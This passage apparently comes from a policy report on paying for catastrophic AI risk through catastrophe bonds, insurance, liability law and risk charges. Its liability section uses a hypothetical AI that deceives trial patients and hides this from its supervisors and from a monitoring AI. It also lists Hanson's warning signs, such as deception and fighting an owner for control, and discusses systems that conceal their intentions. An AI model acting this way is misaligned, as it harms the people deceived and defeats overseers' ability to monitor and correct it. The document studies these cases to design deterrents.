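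Organisers can at least avoid penalising people who disagree with the panel. The tournament asked for each person's own forecast separately, so someone who believed the risk was 10% could say so and still win a prize for predicting that others would say 1%. Her own forecast would be on record for others to examine, though it would not earn her a prize.

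## Catastrophe bonds and insurance

A catastrophe bond lets a company collect the money for a disaster before it happens, much as reciprocal scoring lets an organiser pay forecasters before anyone knows whether a disaster will happen. Investors hand over the full sum at the start and earn high interest on it. If the disaster occurs, they lose some or all of the money, and nobody has to pursue them for it.

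### How a catastrophe bond works

In November 2010 the insurer American Family wanted protection against an unusually bad run of thunderstorms and tornadoes in the United States, so it set up a separate company, Mariah Re. Investors paid Mariah Re $100 million, which it immediately put into US Treasury securities. Conversable Economist's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018) takes this example from the Chicago Fed.

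American Family was the sponsor, the party that wants protection. Mariah Re was a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the investors' money and carry out the contract. The $100 million was the collateral. Each year investors in such a bond receive whatever the collateral earns, plus a premium from the sponsor. If the trigger occurs before the bond matures, the vehicle gives some or all of the collateral to the sponsor. Otherwise the investors get it back. Mariah Re's investors lost the full $100 million after the tornadoes of 2011.

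Suppose an insurer sponsors a $200 million bond against an earthquake with a 2% chance of happening each year. Treasury securities pay 4%, and the insurer adds 6%. In a year without the earthquake, investors receive $20 million, of which $12 million comes from the insurer. The insurer collects only $4 million a year on average, so the other $8 million is the investors' reward for taking the risk.

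A traditional reinsurer can often charge less because it does not keep the full amount in reserve for every customer, but it may fail if most of them claim at once. The sponsor of a bond pays more to have the whole $200 million held in an account, which removes most of the counterparty risk.

Sponsors can choose very specific triggers. Artemis' *What is a catastrophe bond?* gives the example of a bond that pays only for the second hurricane to strike a certain area. Some triggers depend on the sponsor's actual losses, which can take months to add up. Others depend on a measurement such as wind speed, which is quick to check but may not match the damage. For example, the bond would pay nothing if a storm destroyed a town without reaching the required speed at the official weather station.

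### What investors can ignore

Let p be the chance that the trigger occurs within a year, counting only the futures in which people survive. As before, v is what a dollar after the disaster is worth to the investor, compared with a dollar without it. For each dollar in the bond, she loses the dollar if the trigger occurs and otherwise earns extra interest c, on top of what a Treasury security would pay. She breaks even when c(1 − p) = pv, or

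c = pv / (1 − p).

If p is 2% and v is 1, she needs about 2% in extra interest. If the disaster would leave her poorer, so that v is 2, she needs about 4%.

The chance of extinction cancels out of the formula, as it does whenever investors compare two assets that pay on the same date. Fear of extinction would therefore not widen the gap between the bond's interest and a Treasury security's.

Investors can also ignore the size of a disaster once it has used up the collateral. Suppose two AI companies each sponsor a $200 million bond, and each has a 2% chance of triggering it. One company's accident would cost $1 billion, and the other's would kill a million people. If v is the same for both, investors would charge the two companies the same interest.

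### When the collateral failed

Collateral helps only if it keeps its value. In 2008 it emerged that some catastrophe bonds had their collateral in debt linked to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to risky borrowers. Insurance Times reported that many people in the market had not known this. On four of the bonds, the investment bank Lehman Brothers had agreed to a total return swap, in which it received whatever the collateral earned and in exchange promised to pay a steady return and cover any fall in the collateral's value. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008, just as the value of mortgage debt was collapsing.

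The damage unfolded over more than two years. According to Artemis' *Ajax Re catastrophe bond likely to default on interest payment*, the Willow Re bond had already missed an interest payment and Ajax Re was about to miss one. Artemis reported that Carillon, which protected a reinsurer against US hurricanes, could not repay its investors in full because its collateral had lost too much value. Newton Re failed to make its final payment in January 2011, and some of its investors accepted the collateral instead of cash.

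The bonds with Lehman swaps made up only about 4% of a $13.5 billion market, according to Insurance Insider ILS, but investors who thought they were betting only on the weather had also taken on the risk that a bank would fail. Dhillon's *Cutting credit* describes how issuers then changed the structure of new bonds to keep out this kind of credit risk.

Sellers of protection that had set aside too little money did far worse. American International Group, then one of the world's largest insurers, had promised to cover losses on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage-linked debt with top credit ratings. When the debt lost value, AIG's customers demanded cash that it did not have. They could collect only because the US government lent AIG $85 billion the day after Lehman's bankruptcy.

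Banks had made such debt look safe by pooling many loans and dividing the pool into slices, or tranches. The junior slice takes the first losses, and the senior slice loses money only after the junior one is gone. Suppose a pool has two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the senior slice loses money only if both default. The chance of that is 1% if the defaults are independent. But borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so the true chance is higher, and the losses come when investors can least afford them.

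For this reason Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2007), in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, compare senior slices to catastrophe bonds on the economy. They found that an investor in a top-rated slice of an index of company debt could have earned four to five times as much extra interest by taking a comparable risk in stock options. They argue that many investors relied on credit ratings, which estimate how likely a default is but not how bad the economy will be when it happens. In the formula above, those investors treated v as 1 when it was much higher.

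Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) add that slicing magnifies mistakes about the risk of the underlying loans. If each loan in the example really had a 20% chance of default instead of 10%, the senior slice would fail 4% of the time instead of 1%, even if defaults were independent.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Insurers could probably gather enough data to price pandemic cover, according to *Insuring the ‘Uninsurable’* (2022), but they do not offer it because claims would arrive from all over the world at once. In 2017 the World Bank turned to bond investors instead, selling $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranging another $105 million of similar cover to help poor countries respond to outbreaks. The riskier class of bond paid investors 11.1 percentage points above the standard market rate.

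The trigger depended on the number of deaths, how fast the outbreak was growing, and how far it had spread. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because the rules required at least 20 deaths in a second country. For a coronavirus, the bonds also could not pay until at least twelve weeks after the outbreak began.

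Covid met the conditions at the end of March 2020. In late April the World Bank's fund divided about $196 million among 64 countries, roughly $3 million each. By then the virus had killed more than 200,000 people. Investors in the riskier class lost their whole investment, and those in the safer class lost a sixth of theirs.

The collateral worked as intended, but the trigger was too strict. Strict conditions suit investors because they make a payout rarer and harder to dispute. The countries needed looser conditions, since money for containing an outbreak does the most good before the outbreak is large enough to meet strict ones.

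### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Reti and Weil proposed in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026) that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds. The bonds would cover disasters that could cost more than any single insurer could pay, such as a cyberattack that badly damages a power grid. Reti works at a firm that measures AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in a market that would need such measurements.

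They assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. On top of that, investors would want a reward of four to six times the expected loss, because the risk is new and hard to model. (Past catastrophe bonds suggest a multiple of two to five.) The yearly cost to developers would be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the sum covered. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support between about $350 million and $500 million of cover.

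Even $500 million is small for such risks, since it would pay only 2.5% of the $20 billion award that Trout considered when he asked which developers could pay. The cover is also expensive. On Reti and Weil's estimate of the risk, the developers would pay $50 million a year and get back $7 million to $10 million on average. A company that can already avoid paying for its largest losses has little reason to accept those terms, so the market might depend on a legal requirement to buy cover, which Reti and Weil suggest as an option. They think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

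To keep developers careful, each one's payments would rise or fall with its score on a Catastrophic Risk Index, which an industry body or standards authority would compile from independent safety tests. If a developer had $100 million of cover and a bad score raised its rate from 10% to 14%, it would pay an extra $4 million a year. That is small next to the hundreds of millions a year that Reti and Weil say leading developers already spend on safety research and compliance. With $1 billion of cover, the extra payment would be $40 million, which might change some decisions. The index could have more influence by forcing developers to publish risk measurements and submit to outside audits.

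Reti and Weil discuss several possible triggers. Court awards would be accurate, but victims might wait years for the money. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, would allow quick payment but be hard to define. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid arguments about which company was responsible, but it would weaken each company's incentive to be careful, because all would share the cost of one company's carelessness. One compromise is to move the money into escrow when a measurable failure occurs and release it after a court confirms who is liable.

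Readers on AI Frontiers thought the triggers were the weak point. One asked what would happen if the resources were in the name of a human who took orders from the AI. Another objected that in the disasters people worry about most, "there will be no courts, no measurement, no industry."

AI bonds would also be riskier for investors than ordinary catastrophe bonds. An earthquake seldom moves the stock market much, but an AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond would probably bring down technology shares. Investors would lose on both at once, so v would be above 1. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That bet would lose money while the shares kept rising.

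They add that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors found the trigger too vague or already owned too many technology shares.

A related design, AI risk bonds, covers failures of today's systems, such as a chatbot that keeps giving confident false answers where accuracy matters. Each developer would write its own trigger, and independent auditors would rate the system for investors. The model behind the design assumes that investors see a system's possible impact as a bell-shaped distribution. If the impact falls below a threshold, the bond pays out and investors lose their money. With an expected impact of 0, a threshold of −5 and a spread of 2, investors estimate a 7.6% chance of loss. If the developer discloses enough to halve the spread, their estimate falls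 to 0.7%, and they accept less interest.

This rewards a developer for disclosing information, unless the information is bad news. It also rewards writing a trigger that almost never leads to a payout. Moving the threshold from −5 to −10 would cut the chance of a payout from 7.6% to 0.7% without making the system any safer. Investors would be happy with that trigger because they have no stake in whether victims receive money, so a regulator would have to insist on a minimum standard for triggers.

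Reti and Weil expect their bonds to also make extinction less likely, because developers would improve their safety practices in general. This depends on whether the same precautions prevent both kinds of disaster. Stopping criminals from stealing a powerful model might help with both. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping to write ransomware would reduce the payouts on a bond, but would not protect against a system that had learned to deceive its developers.

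### What insurance covers in late 2026

Until recently, most business insurance covered losses from AI because the policies did not mention it, which lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this is ending. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard American policies introduced a clause, CG 40 47, that insurers can add to general liability cover. The clause excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, and defines generative AI broadly enough to include most systems that produce text, images or code.

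Insurers worry that AI can turn one mistake into thousands of claims. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI vision system on a production line, which could pass a whole run of defective products before anyone noticed. For an insurer, the resulting claims would be more like those from an earthquake than those from a series of separate fires, because they would all share one cause.

*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November AI exclusions were spreading through both general liability policies and those that cover professional mistakes. Many other policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a think-tank report that found this omission could leave claims open to dispute. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says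 that most companies have not bought special AI policies and that insurers are removing AI cover faster than they are adding it. Her company sells evidence to insurers that want to price AI risk, so she benefits if they take the gap in cover seriously.

Start-ups have begun to fill the gap. Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions, and cover part of the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Others include Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

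Catastrophes are largely uninsured with or without the new clauses. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

An exclusion removes the moral hazard of insurance, but it also removes an insurer who might have inspected the company.

### When insurers reduce harm

To judge whether insurance would make an industry safer, Trout first considers how careless an uninsured company would be as a result of competition, overconfidence or a lack of assets. He then asks whether an insurer has the means and the motive to make the company more careful. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer prevents more harm than the moral hazard from insurance causes.

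Trout finds that insurers try hardest when a few large customers each have a lot of cover. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million receive far more attention than smaller ones. An insurer can wait for claims and adjust its prices afterwards when losses are small and frequent, but not when a single loss might bankrupt it. He cites studies of pollution that fit this pattern. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them more careful.

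One way to test whether insurers can price rare disasters is to compare the claims they pay with the premiums they collect. The NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, yet cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4% of their premiums. Life insurers came through Covid fairly well because they had planned for pandemics. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily, partly because courts rejected exclusions they had expected to protect them.

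Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards many refused to cover terrorism, and the price per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

Trout concludes that insurers price dangers reasonably well once they have recognised them, but fail badly with dangers they have not thought of. The first claim is less well supported for the worst disasters. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers stayed profitable partly by excluding catastrophes or limiting what they would pay for them, so their record shows little about whether they could have priced the catastrophes they left out.

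### An insurer for the leading developers

Trout would require only the few most advanced AI developers to buy insurance, and only against specific catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, with no exclusions for critical infrastructure or for chemical, biological and nuclear harm. He would not let them insure themselves through a subsidiary, because it would be unlikely to challenge its parent company's judgement.

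Existing insurers would probably not supply this. From conversations in the industry, Trout expects some might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of that sum, but that little would be available much beyond $500 million. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers failed to agree, the government could force existing insurers to share the risk in a pool, as American insurers do for nuclear plants.

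A single insurer covering several firms can have more reason to pay for safety research than separate insurers would. In the earlier example, a firm with $1 billion in assets could cut the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 2% to 1% by spending $50 million. If the firm had $2 billion of insurance, it and its insurer could lose $3 billion between them, so the precaution would save them only $30 million on average and neither would want to pay for it. But if the same $50 million bought research that halved the risk at five such firms, an insurer covering all five would save an average of $100 million in claims. If the firms had different insurers, each insurer would save $20 million and might wait for another to pay.

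A mutual could draw on the developers' own engineers, who know the technology best. But the developers would also own the mutual, which is supposed to correct their optimism, and they would want low premiums. Trout would require the insurer to have a high financial strength rating so that it could resist this pressure.

His employer could benefit from a growing market, though it did not fund the research. He accepts that no commercial insurer can cover extinction, and hopes that preventing smaller catastrophes will also make extinction less likely. Like Reti and Weil, he assumes that smaller catastrophes and extinction have similar causes.

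### The case against relying on insurers

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are much less hopeful in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, because of what happened in cyber insurance. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers knew little about how often attacks happened or what they cost. Insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires, which missed important details about how the customers' defences worked. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often saved nothing on its premium.

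Insurers also did not know which defences worked best. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes preferred not to record what had gone wrong, in case victims used the record in court. This reduced insurers' payouts but made the next attack harder to prevent. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with AI, where experts agree even less about which precautions work and a victim may never learn that an attacker used AI.

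Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more favourable account, in which nervous insurers helped make multi-factor authentication standard. This type of login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but say that insurers often lack good evidence about which security measures work best.

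The two sides also explain a surge in ransomware claims differently. Trout attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 to Covid, which sent employees home to work on less secure systems. Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge to 2019 and blame attackers who changed their methods. If they are right about the date, the pandemic cannot explain the whole surge. Their explanation is also more worrying for insuring AI, because AI changes even faster than attackers' methods.

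Separating an insurer's profits from its effect on safety resolves much of the disagreement. An insurer that charges every customer the same percentage of revenue can make money while giving none of them a reason to be careful. Trout concedes that good overall pricing is little evidence of how well insurers judge individual companies. But he argues that even crude premiums make a dangerous business more expensive, so companies do less of it, and that insurers can refuse cover to anyone who lacks basic protections. This could slow the release of risky systems, but developers would not learn from it how to make them safe.

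Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report AI incidents, which would also give insurers better data. For disasters that have never happened, where such reports cannot help, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest copying a programme that the US government created after the 2001 attacks. After a terrorist attack, the government pays most of the losses above a certain level. Once a year it also describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced an estimate of more than $240 billion.

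The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, so a similar one for AI would be cheap. It would make insurers think about the kinds of danger that Trout finds they miss. But the exercise measures insurance claims, and nobody would make a claim after extinction. To include the worst scenarios, officials would have to ask for estimates of how likely they are and how many people would die.

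## Liability law and charges paid before any harm

A court can award damages only after somebody suffers harm, and only against a defendant that still exists. Even then, victims can collect no more than the defendant and its insurers can pay. American lawmakers have faced this problem with nuclear power since the 1950s, because a single accident could bankrupt almost any company that owned the reactor.

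### How the United States covers nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor owners liable for the harm an accident does to the public. If the accident releases a lot of radiation, they must give up most of their legal defences. In return, the Act caps what they owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains where the money would come from.

| Source of money | Maximum for one accident |
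|---|---|
| Private insurance on the site | $0.5 billion |
| $158 million from each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge on those contributions | $0.75 billion |
| Total | $16.3 billion |

Owners pay for the insurance every year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. Owners make the pooled contributions only after an accident that costs more than $500 million, which has never happened. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, including living expenses for families who left the area.

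No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take about seven years.

The owners owe nothing above the cap. Congress would decide whether victims received more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Householders could not claim on their own policies, because all American property and liability insurance excludes nuclear accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, which would leave more than $42 billion of damage above the cap.

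The Act is better at compensating victims than at deterring accidents. An owner whose reactor caused a $16 billion accident would contribute about $166 million, the same as an owner across the country. She would also lose her reactor. She has a reason to press other owners to be careful, since she would help pay for their accidents. But preventing harm above the cap doesn't reduce the compensation any owner pays.

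*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar backstop for AI, in which the rest of the industry would pay what a bankrupt developer could not. The nuclear pool draws on 95 reactors. Five AI developers would each have to contribute more than $3 billion to match it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks the nuclear model is wrong for AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024), he argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so they can prevent accidents through rules and use liability mainly to compensate victims. Nobody can yet write rules that would make a very capable AI system safe, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves.

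### Charging for a near miss

Tort law lets people sue for harm other than a broken contract. Most tort cases depend on negligence, so the victim must show that the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was important enough to justify the risk. Someone injured by an AI system would have to identify a precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is hard when even the developers do not know how to make these systems reliable.

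Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making AI developers pay for the risks they create. Courts would hold them strictly liable, as they already do for activities such as blasting that are dangerous even when people are careful. Developers would also need liability insurance, and more cover for systems with more dangerous abilities. A developer who dismissed the danger would then have to convince an insurer that the risk was low before releasing a system.

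Insurance can pay for harm only up to some limit. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil put the largest available policies at around $10 billion. The industry people Trout consulted expected much less for AI, with little coverage available beyond $500 million.

Weil's main proposal for harm above that limit is to charge the developer after a near miss for the catastrophe it risked. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which they sometimes already award on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss. At that point the developer would still be solvent and the courts would still be functioning.

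Suppose an AI system is running a clinical trial of a risky drug and has trouble recruiting patients honestly. It deceives 100 people into joining and hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that is monitoring it. Each patient suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that releasing the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Split among the 100 patients, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages, in addition to $100,000 for the injury.

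*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, in which Weil sets out the details, gives a formula for each victim's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the average uninsurable harm that the developer risked, which is $2 billion in this case. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total loss for which people could realistically recover damages. EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and EA is the average of EP across all the injuries. EP is 1 if precautions that halved the injuries would also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only 10%.

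Suppose the same system also overcharged 100 customers by $100,000 each because of a simple accounting bug. CT is now $20 million. Preventing the deception would do a lot to prevent a catastrophe, so EP is 1 for the patients, but fixing the bug would do little, so it is 0.2 for the customers. The average is 0.6. Each patient receives

$2 billion × ($100,000 / $20 million) × (1 / 0.6) = $16.7 million,

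and each customer receives $3.3 million. The developer still pays $2 billion in total, but most of it goes to victims of the failure that could have led to something worse.

### Hanson's list of warning signs

Robin Hanson proposed a simpler rule in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson reasoned that for every such disaster there should be many similar incidents that stop short of it, for example because the AI tries to hide its plans and fails. He would hold owners strictly liable for these incidents, require insurance, and set the damages at

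D = (M + H) × Fᴺ.

H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would choose M and F in advance. N is now the number of these eight warning signs that contributed to the harm: the system improved itself, acted as an agent, handled a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had a negligent owner, changed its values greatly, fought its owner for control, or stole other people's property.

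Suppose M is $10 million, F is 2, and the clinical trial shows three of the signs. The developer owes $20 million × 2³, or $160 million. If all eight signs were present, it would owe $5.1 billion. If F were 4, it would owe $1.3 billion for three signs and $1.3 trillion for eight.

M makes a serious warning expensive even if it does little damage. With F at 2, a warning with three signs and almost no harm would still cost $80 million. Weil's formula spreads the charge over the victims' losses, so no one can collect if there are no losses.

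Hanson chose a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil told AXRP that the formula leaves more discretion than it appears to, because a system can be partly self-improving or somewhat deceptive. He also saw little reason to weight all eight signs equally. His own formula is meant to track the size of the risk directly, but its inputs are harder to estimate. He would welcome a simpler approximation if researchers could find a good one.

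Yudkowsky, who is usually sceptical of modest AI policies, thought Hanson's rule might help if governments enforced it worldwide. Another post, *Foom Liability*, suggests requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

Both rules can award victims far more than they lost. A patient in Weil's example gains $20 million from a $100,000 injury, so some people might welcome such an accident or even try to cause one. Hanson later suggested paying part of the money to a much wider group than the victims.

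### If there is no near miss

In Weil's example, the developer pays $2 billion for a risk worth $2 billion, but only because the small accident happened. If there was only a 10% chance that the system would reveal its faults this way, the developer would expect to pay just $200 million before releasing it, a tenth of the expected harm.

The formula can correct for this if CT is the loss that the developer should have expected in advance. A 10% chance of $10 million of injuries is an expected loss of $1 million. If CT is $1 million instead of $10 million, each patient receives $200 million and the developer pays $20 billion, which is the right charge for an event with a 10% chance of happening. Weil defines CT as this expected loss, but he suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did, which would bring the total back to $2 billion.

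A developer may also be unable to pay the correct award. Trout found that several of the smaller developers probably could not pay $20 billion. When near misses are rarer, each award must be larger, so it is more likely to exceed what the developer has.

A system that could hide its intentions until it was strong enough to succeed might give no warning. If it gave none, the expected charge would be zero under any formula. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that his proposal would not work for such dangers.

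Weil doubts that such dangers are typical. A system's only goal might be to complete its current task, which would give it no reason to avoid being caught afterwards, or it might try to take control and fail. A developer also cannot know in advance exactly how a new system will fail, so it has to consider how slightly different versions might behave. Weil argues that developers would take more care as soon as they expected to pay for a near miss, so in principle the rule could work without any developer ever paying.

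That last argument works only if developers believe that a near miss is likely, that someone will recognise it, and that a court will make them pay. Nobody will sue over an incident that a company discovers and fixes privately. People who are harmed may also blame the drug or the doctor and never learn that an AI system deceived anyone.

### Fixing small accidents and leaving the large risk

A developer facing enormous damages for small accidents might work hard to prevent those accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train a system not to tell the lies that patients tend to discover, but the system would still deceive people when the stakes were higher.

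This is why Weil emphasizes EP so heavily. A developer that fixed the accounting bug would avoid compensating the customers, but it would still owe the full $2 billion charge, all of which would go to the 100 patients. The developer can reduce the charge only by reducing N.

Weil acknowledges a gap in this defence. If the developer eliminates every small accident, nobody can sue and the charge disappears. A developer that can eliminate nearly all of them therefore has a strong financial reason to eliminate the rest, even if the catastrophic risk is as large as before. EP does not help at that point, because courts can apply the formula only after at least one injury. EP is also hard to estimate, because a jury would have to know which precautions the developer would have taken and how much each would have reduced a risk that nobody has observed.

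### Asking a jury about a disaster that did not happen

Jurors would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests they rely on tests of the AI system. For each way it might cause a catastrophe, experts would estimate the chance that it was capable of doing so and the chance that it would try if it could. They would multiply these chances by the harm and add up the results. The total would be a minimum, because the experts would miss some possibilities.

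Expert witnesses could disagree widely about the risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, domain experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. If one side's witness used an estimate like the experts' and the other side's used one like the superforecasters', they could justify awards of $16 billion and $2 billion for the same incident.

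Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, even an unwritten one. A jury would at least know how a particular system had failed, while a regulator has to decide before anything goes wrong. This advantage is limited because Weil also wants the jury to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at the time of release. The accident can show what the developer should have checked, but the jury should not treat a catastrophe as likely just because something went wrong.

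He adds that juries do not need to be precise, as long as they are not biased in one direction. That would be enough if developers could pay every award, but when an award can exceed a developer's assets, even unbiased errors reduce what the developer expects to pay. Suppose the correct charge is $2 billion, the developer has exactly that much, and half of all juries would award $200 million while the other half would award $3.8 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer can pay only $2 billion of the larger one, so it expects to pay $1.1 billion.

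Existing law is a further obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has ruled that awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. In the clinical trial, that would limit punitive damages to $90 million, less than 5% of the $2 billion. Courts have also not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's argument from the 1990s that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a defendant escapes liability. Weil thinks courts could change their approach but probably will not. He puts more hope in legislation, partly because legislatures could announce the rule before the first accident.

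### Paying everyone in advance

The surest way to avoid these problems is to charge for the risk itself ex ante, before anyone knows whether harm will follow. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed "apocalypse insurance". Ordinary insurance against extinction would be almost free, because the insurer would never have to pay a claim. Soares would instead have AI developers pay the people whose lives they put at risk, while those people are alive to spend the money.

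American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. At that value, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction costs $10 per person, or $80 billion for the world's eight billion people. A developer that could raise $1 trillion could afford to impose a risk of at most about one in 80,000.

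Unlike Weil's punitive damages, this charge does not depend on a near miss. It also affects a developer that expects never to face a court. But the payment must be money that people can use now. Soares suggests that developers might pay partly with a share of the future value of their technology. If people could not sell their share until the technology succeeded, it would pay out only if they survived, and would be worth nothing in the disaster it was meant to compensate them for.

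#### Who sets the probability

If the risk is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the price rises from $80 billion to $8 trillion. The price for AI development as a whole would be much higher. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% risk from AI by 2100 implies a payment of about $300 trillion, or about two and a half years of world output, and the experts' estimate of 3% implies $2,400 trillion. Charging for the risk at almost any published estimate would therefore stop the industry. Soares favours an international shutdown of advanced AI development and does not expect any government to adopt his insurance scheme.

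The method is also unreliable for such large totals, because a price based on small risks understates what people would demand for large ones. Someone might accept $10 for a one-in-a-million risk but refuse $1 million for a one-in-ten risk, even though the price per unit of risk is the same.

A regulator charging for one new system would need an estimate of the risk from that system, which forecasting tournaments do not provide. The regulator could commission its own estimates, but developers would have billions of dollars at stake in the results.

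Soares presents the payment as a voluntary trade, like paying a neighbour who lives under a flight path. If all eight billion people had to agree, one person could block the project by refusing every offer. In practice a government would have to set the price and impose it on everybody, so the payment would work like a tax whose proceeds go to the public.

#### How to credit benefits

People might accept a risk without payment if the technology that created it also protected them. Suppose a new AI system would add a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but would find treatments that cut everyone's annual risk of death by three in a million. Over a year, people would be safer with it than without it.

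The developer may not deserve credit for the whole reduction. If a more careful rival would release an equally useful system six months later without the extinction risk, the first developer adds only six months of treatments, a reduction of 1.5 in a million. If the rival is two months behind, the reduction is only 0.5 in a million, which is less than the extinction risk. Soares leaves open whether developers should be able to borrow against all the value their AI could create, or only against the part that would not have come without them.

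Weil would treat the benefits and dangers of research separately. Governments can reward useful research with grants, tax credits and prizes, and still charge developers for the full risk they create. A developer would then gain by making its system safer, even if the system was already very useful.

#### Payments across borders

If the United States charged only for the risk to its own 340 million people, the price of a one-in-a-million risk would fall from $80 billion to $3.4 billion. American developers would have no reason to consider the other 96% of the people they endangered. Other governments could impose their own charges, but they would struggle to collect from a company with no property in their countries.

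They could refuse to trade with anyone who did not pay, which is roughly how Soares imagines enforcement. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's court judgments, and thinks China and the United States would matter most. Without an agreement, developers could move to a country with no charge. Neither approach works well if governments build the systems themselves, because governments can usually exempt themselves from liability and officials do not pay damages personally.

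Countries would also have to agree on the value of a life. People in poor countries will generally accept less money for the same risk, because they have more urgent uses for it. If the average price were $2 million a life instead of $10 million, the bill would fall to $16 billion. But charging less for risks to poor people would let a developer endanger them more cheaply than rich people, which many governments would find unacceptable. Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, and nobody can pay them now.

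### Risk taxes and deposits

Governments could more simply tax something they can measure, such as the computing used to train a system. Weil once campaigned for carbon taxes, but he told AXRP that a similar tax would suit AI poorly. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while two AI systems trained with the same amount of computing may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The tax would therefore charge careful and careless developers the same amount. It would discourage both from building large systems but give neither a reason to make them safer.

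A tax based on safety test results would target risk more precisely, but the government would need tests that predicted catastrophes. Weil argues that if officials could measure risk that accurately, they might as well decide which systems to allow. He grants that a tax could still be useful, because a developer may know more than officials about whether its system is worth the risk.

Trout has suggested that governments charge developers premiums for disasters that no commercial insurer can cover. Taxpayers are already the insurers of last resort, since governments usually step in after a catastrophe. A premium would make developers pay for that protection in advance. In the case of extinction, there would be no claims to pay, so the premium would amount to a risk tax.

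Another option is to make a developer deposit money before it releases a system. Similarly, a 1977 law requires American coal companies to post a bond before they start mining. They get it back in stages as they restore the land.

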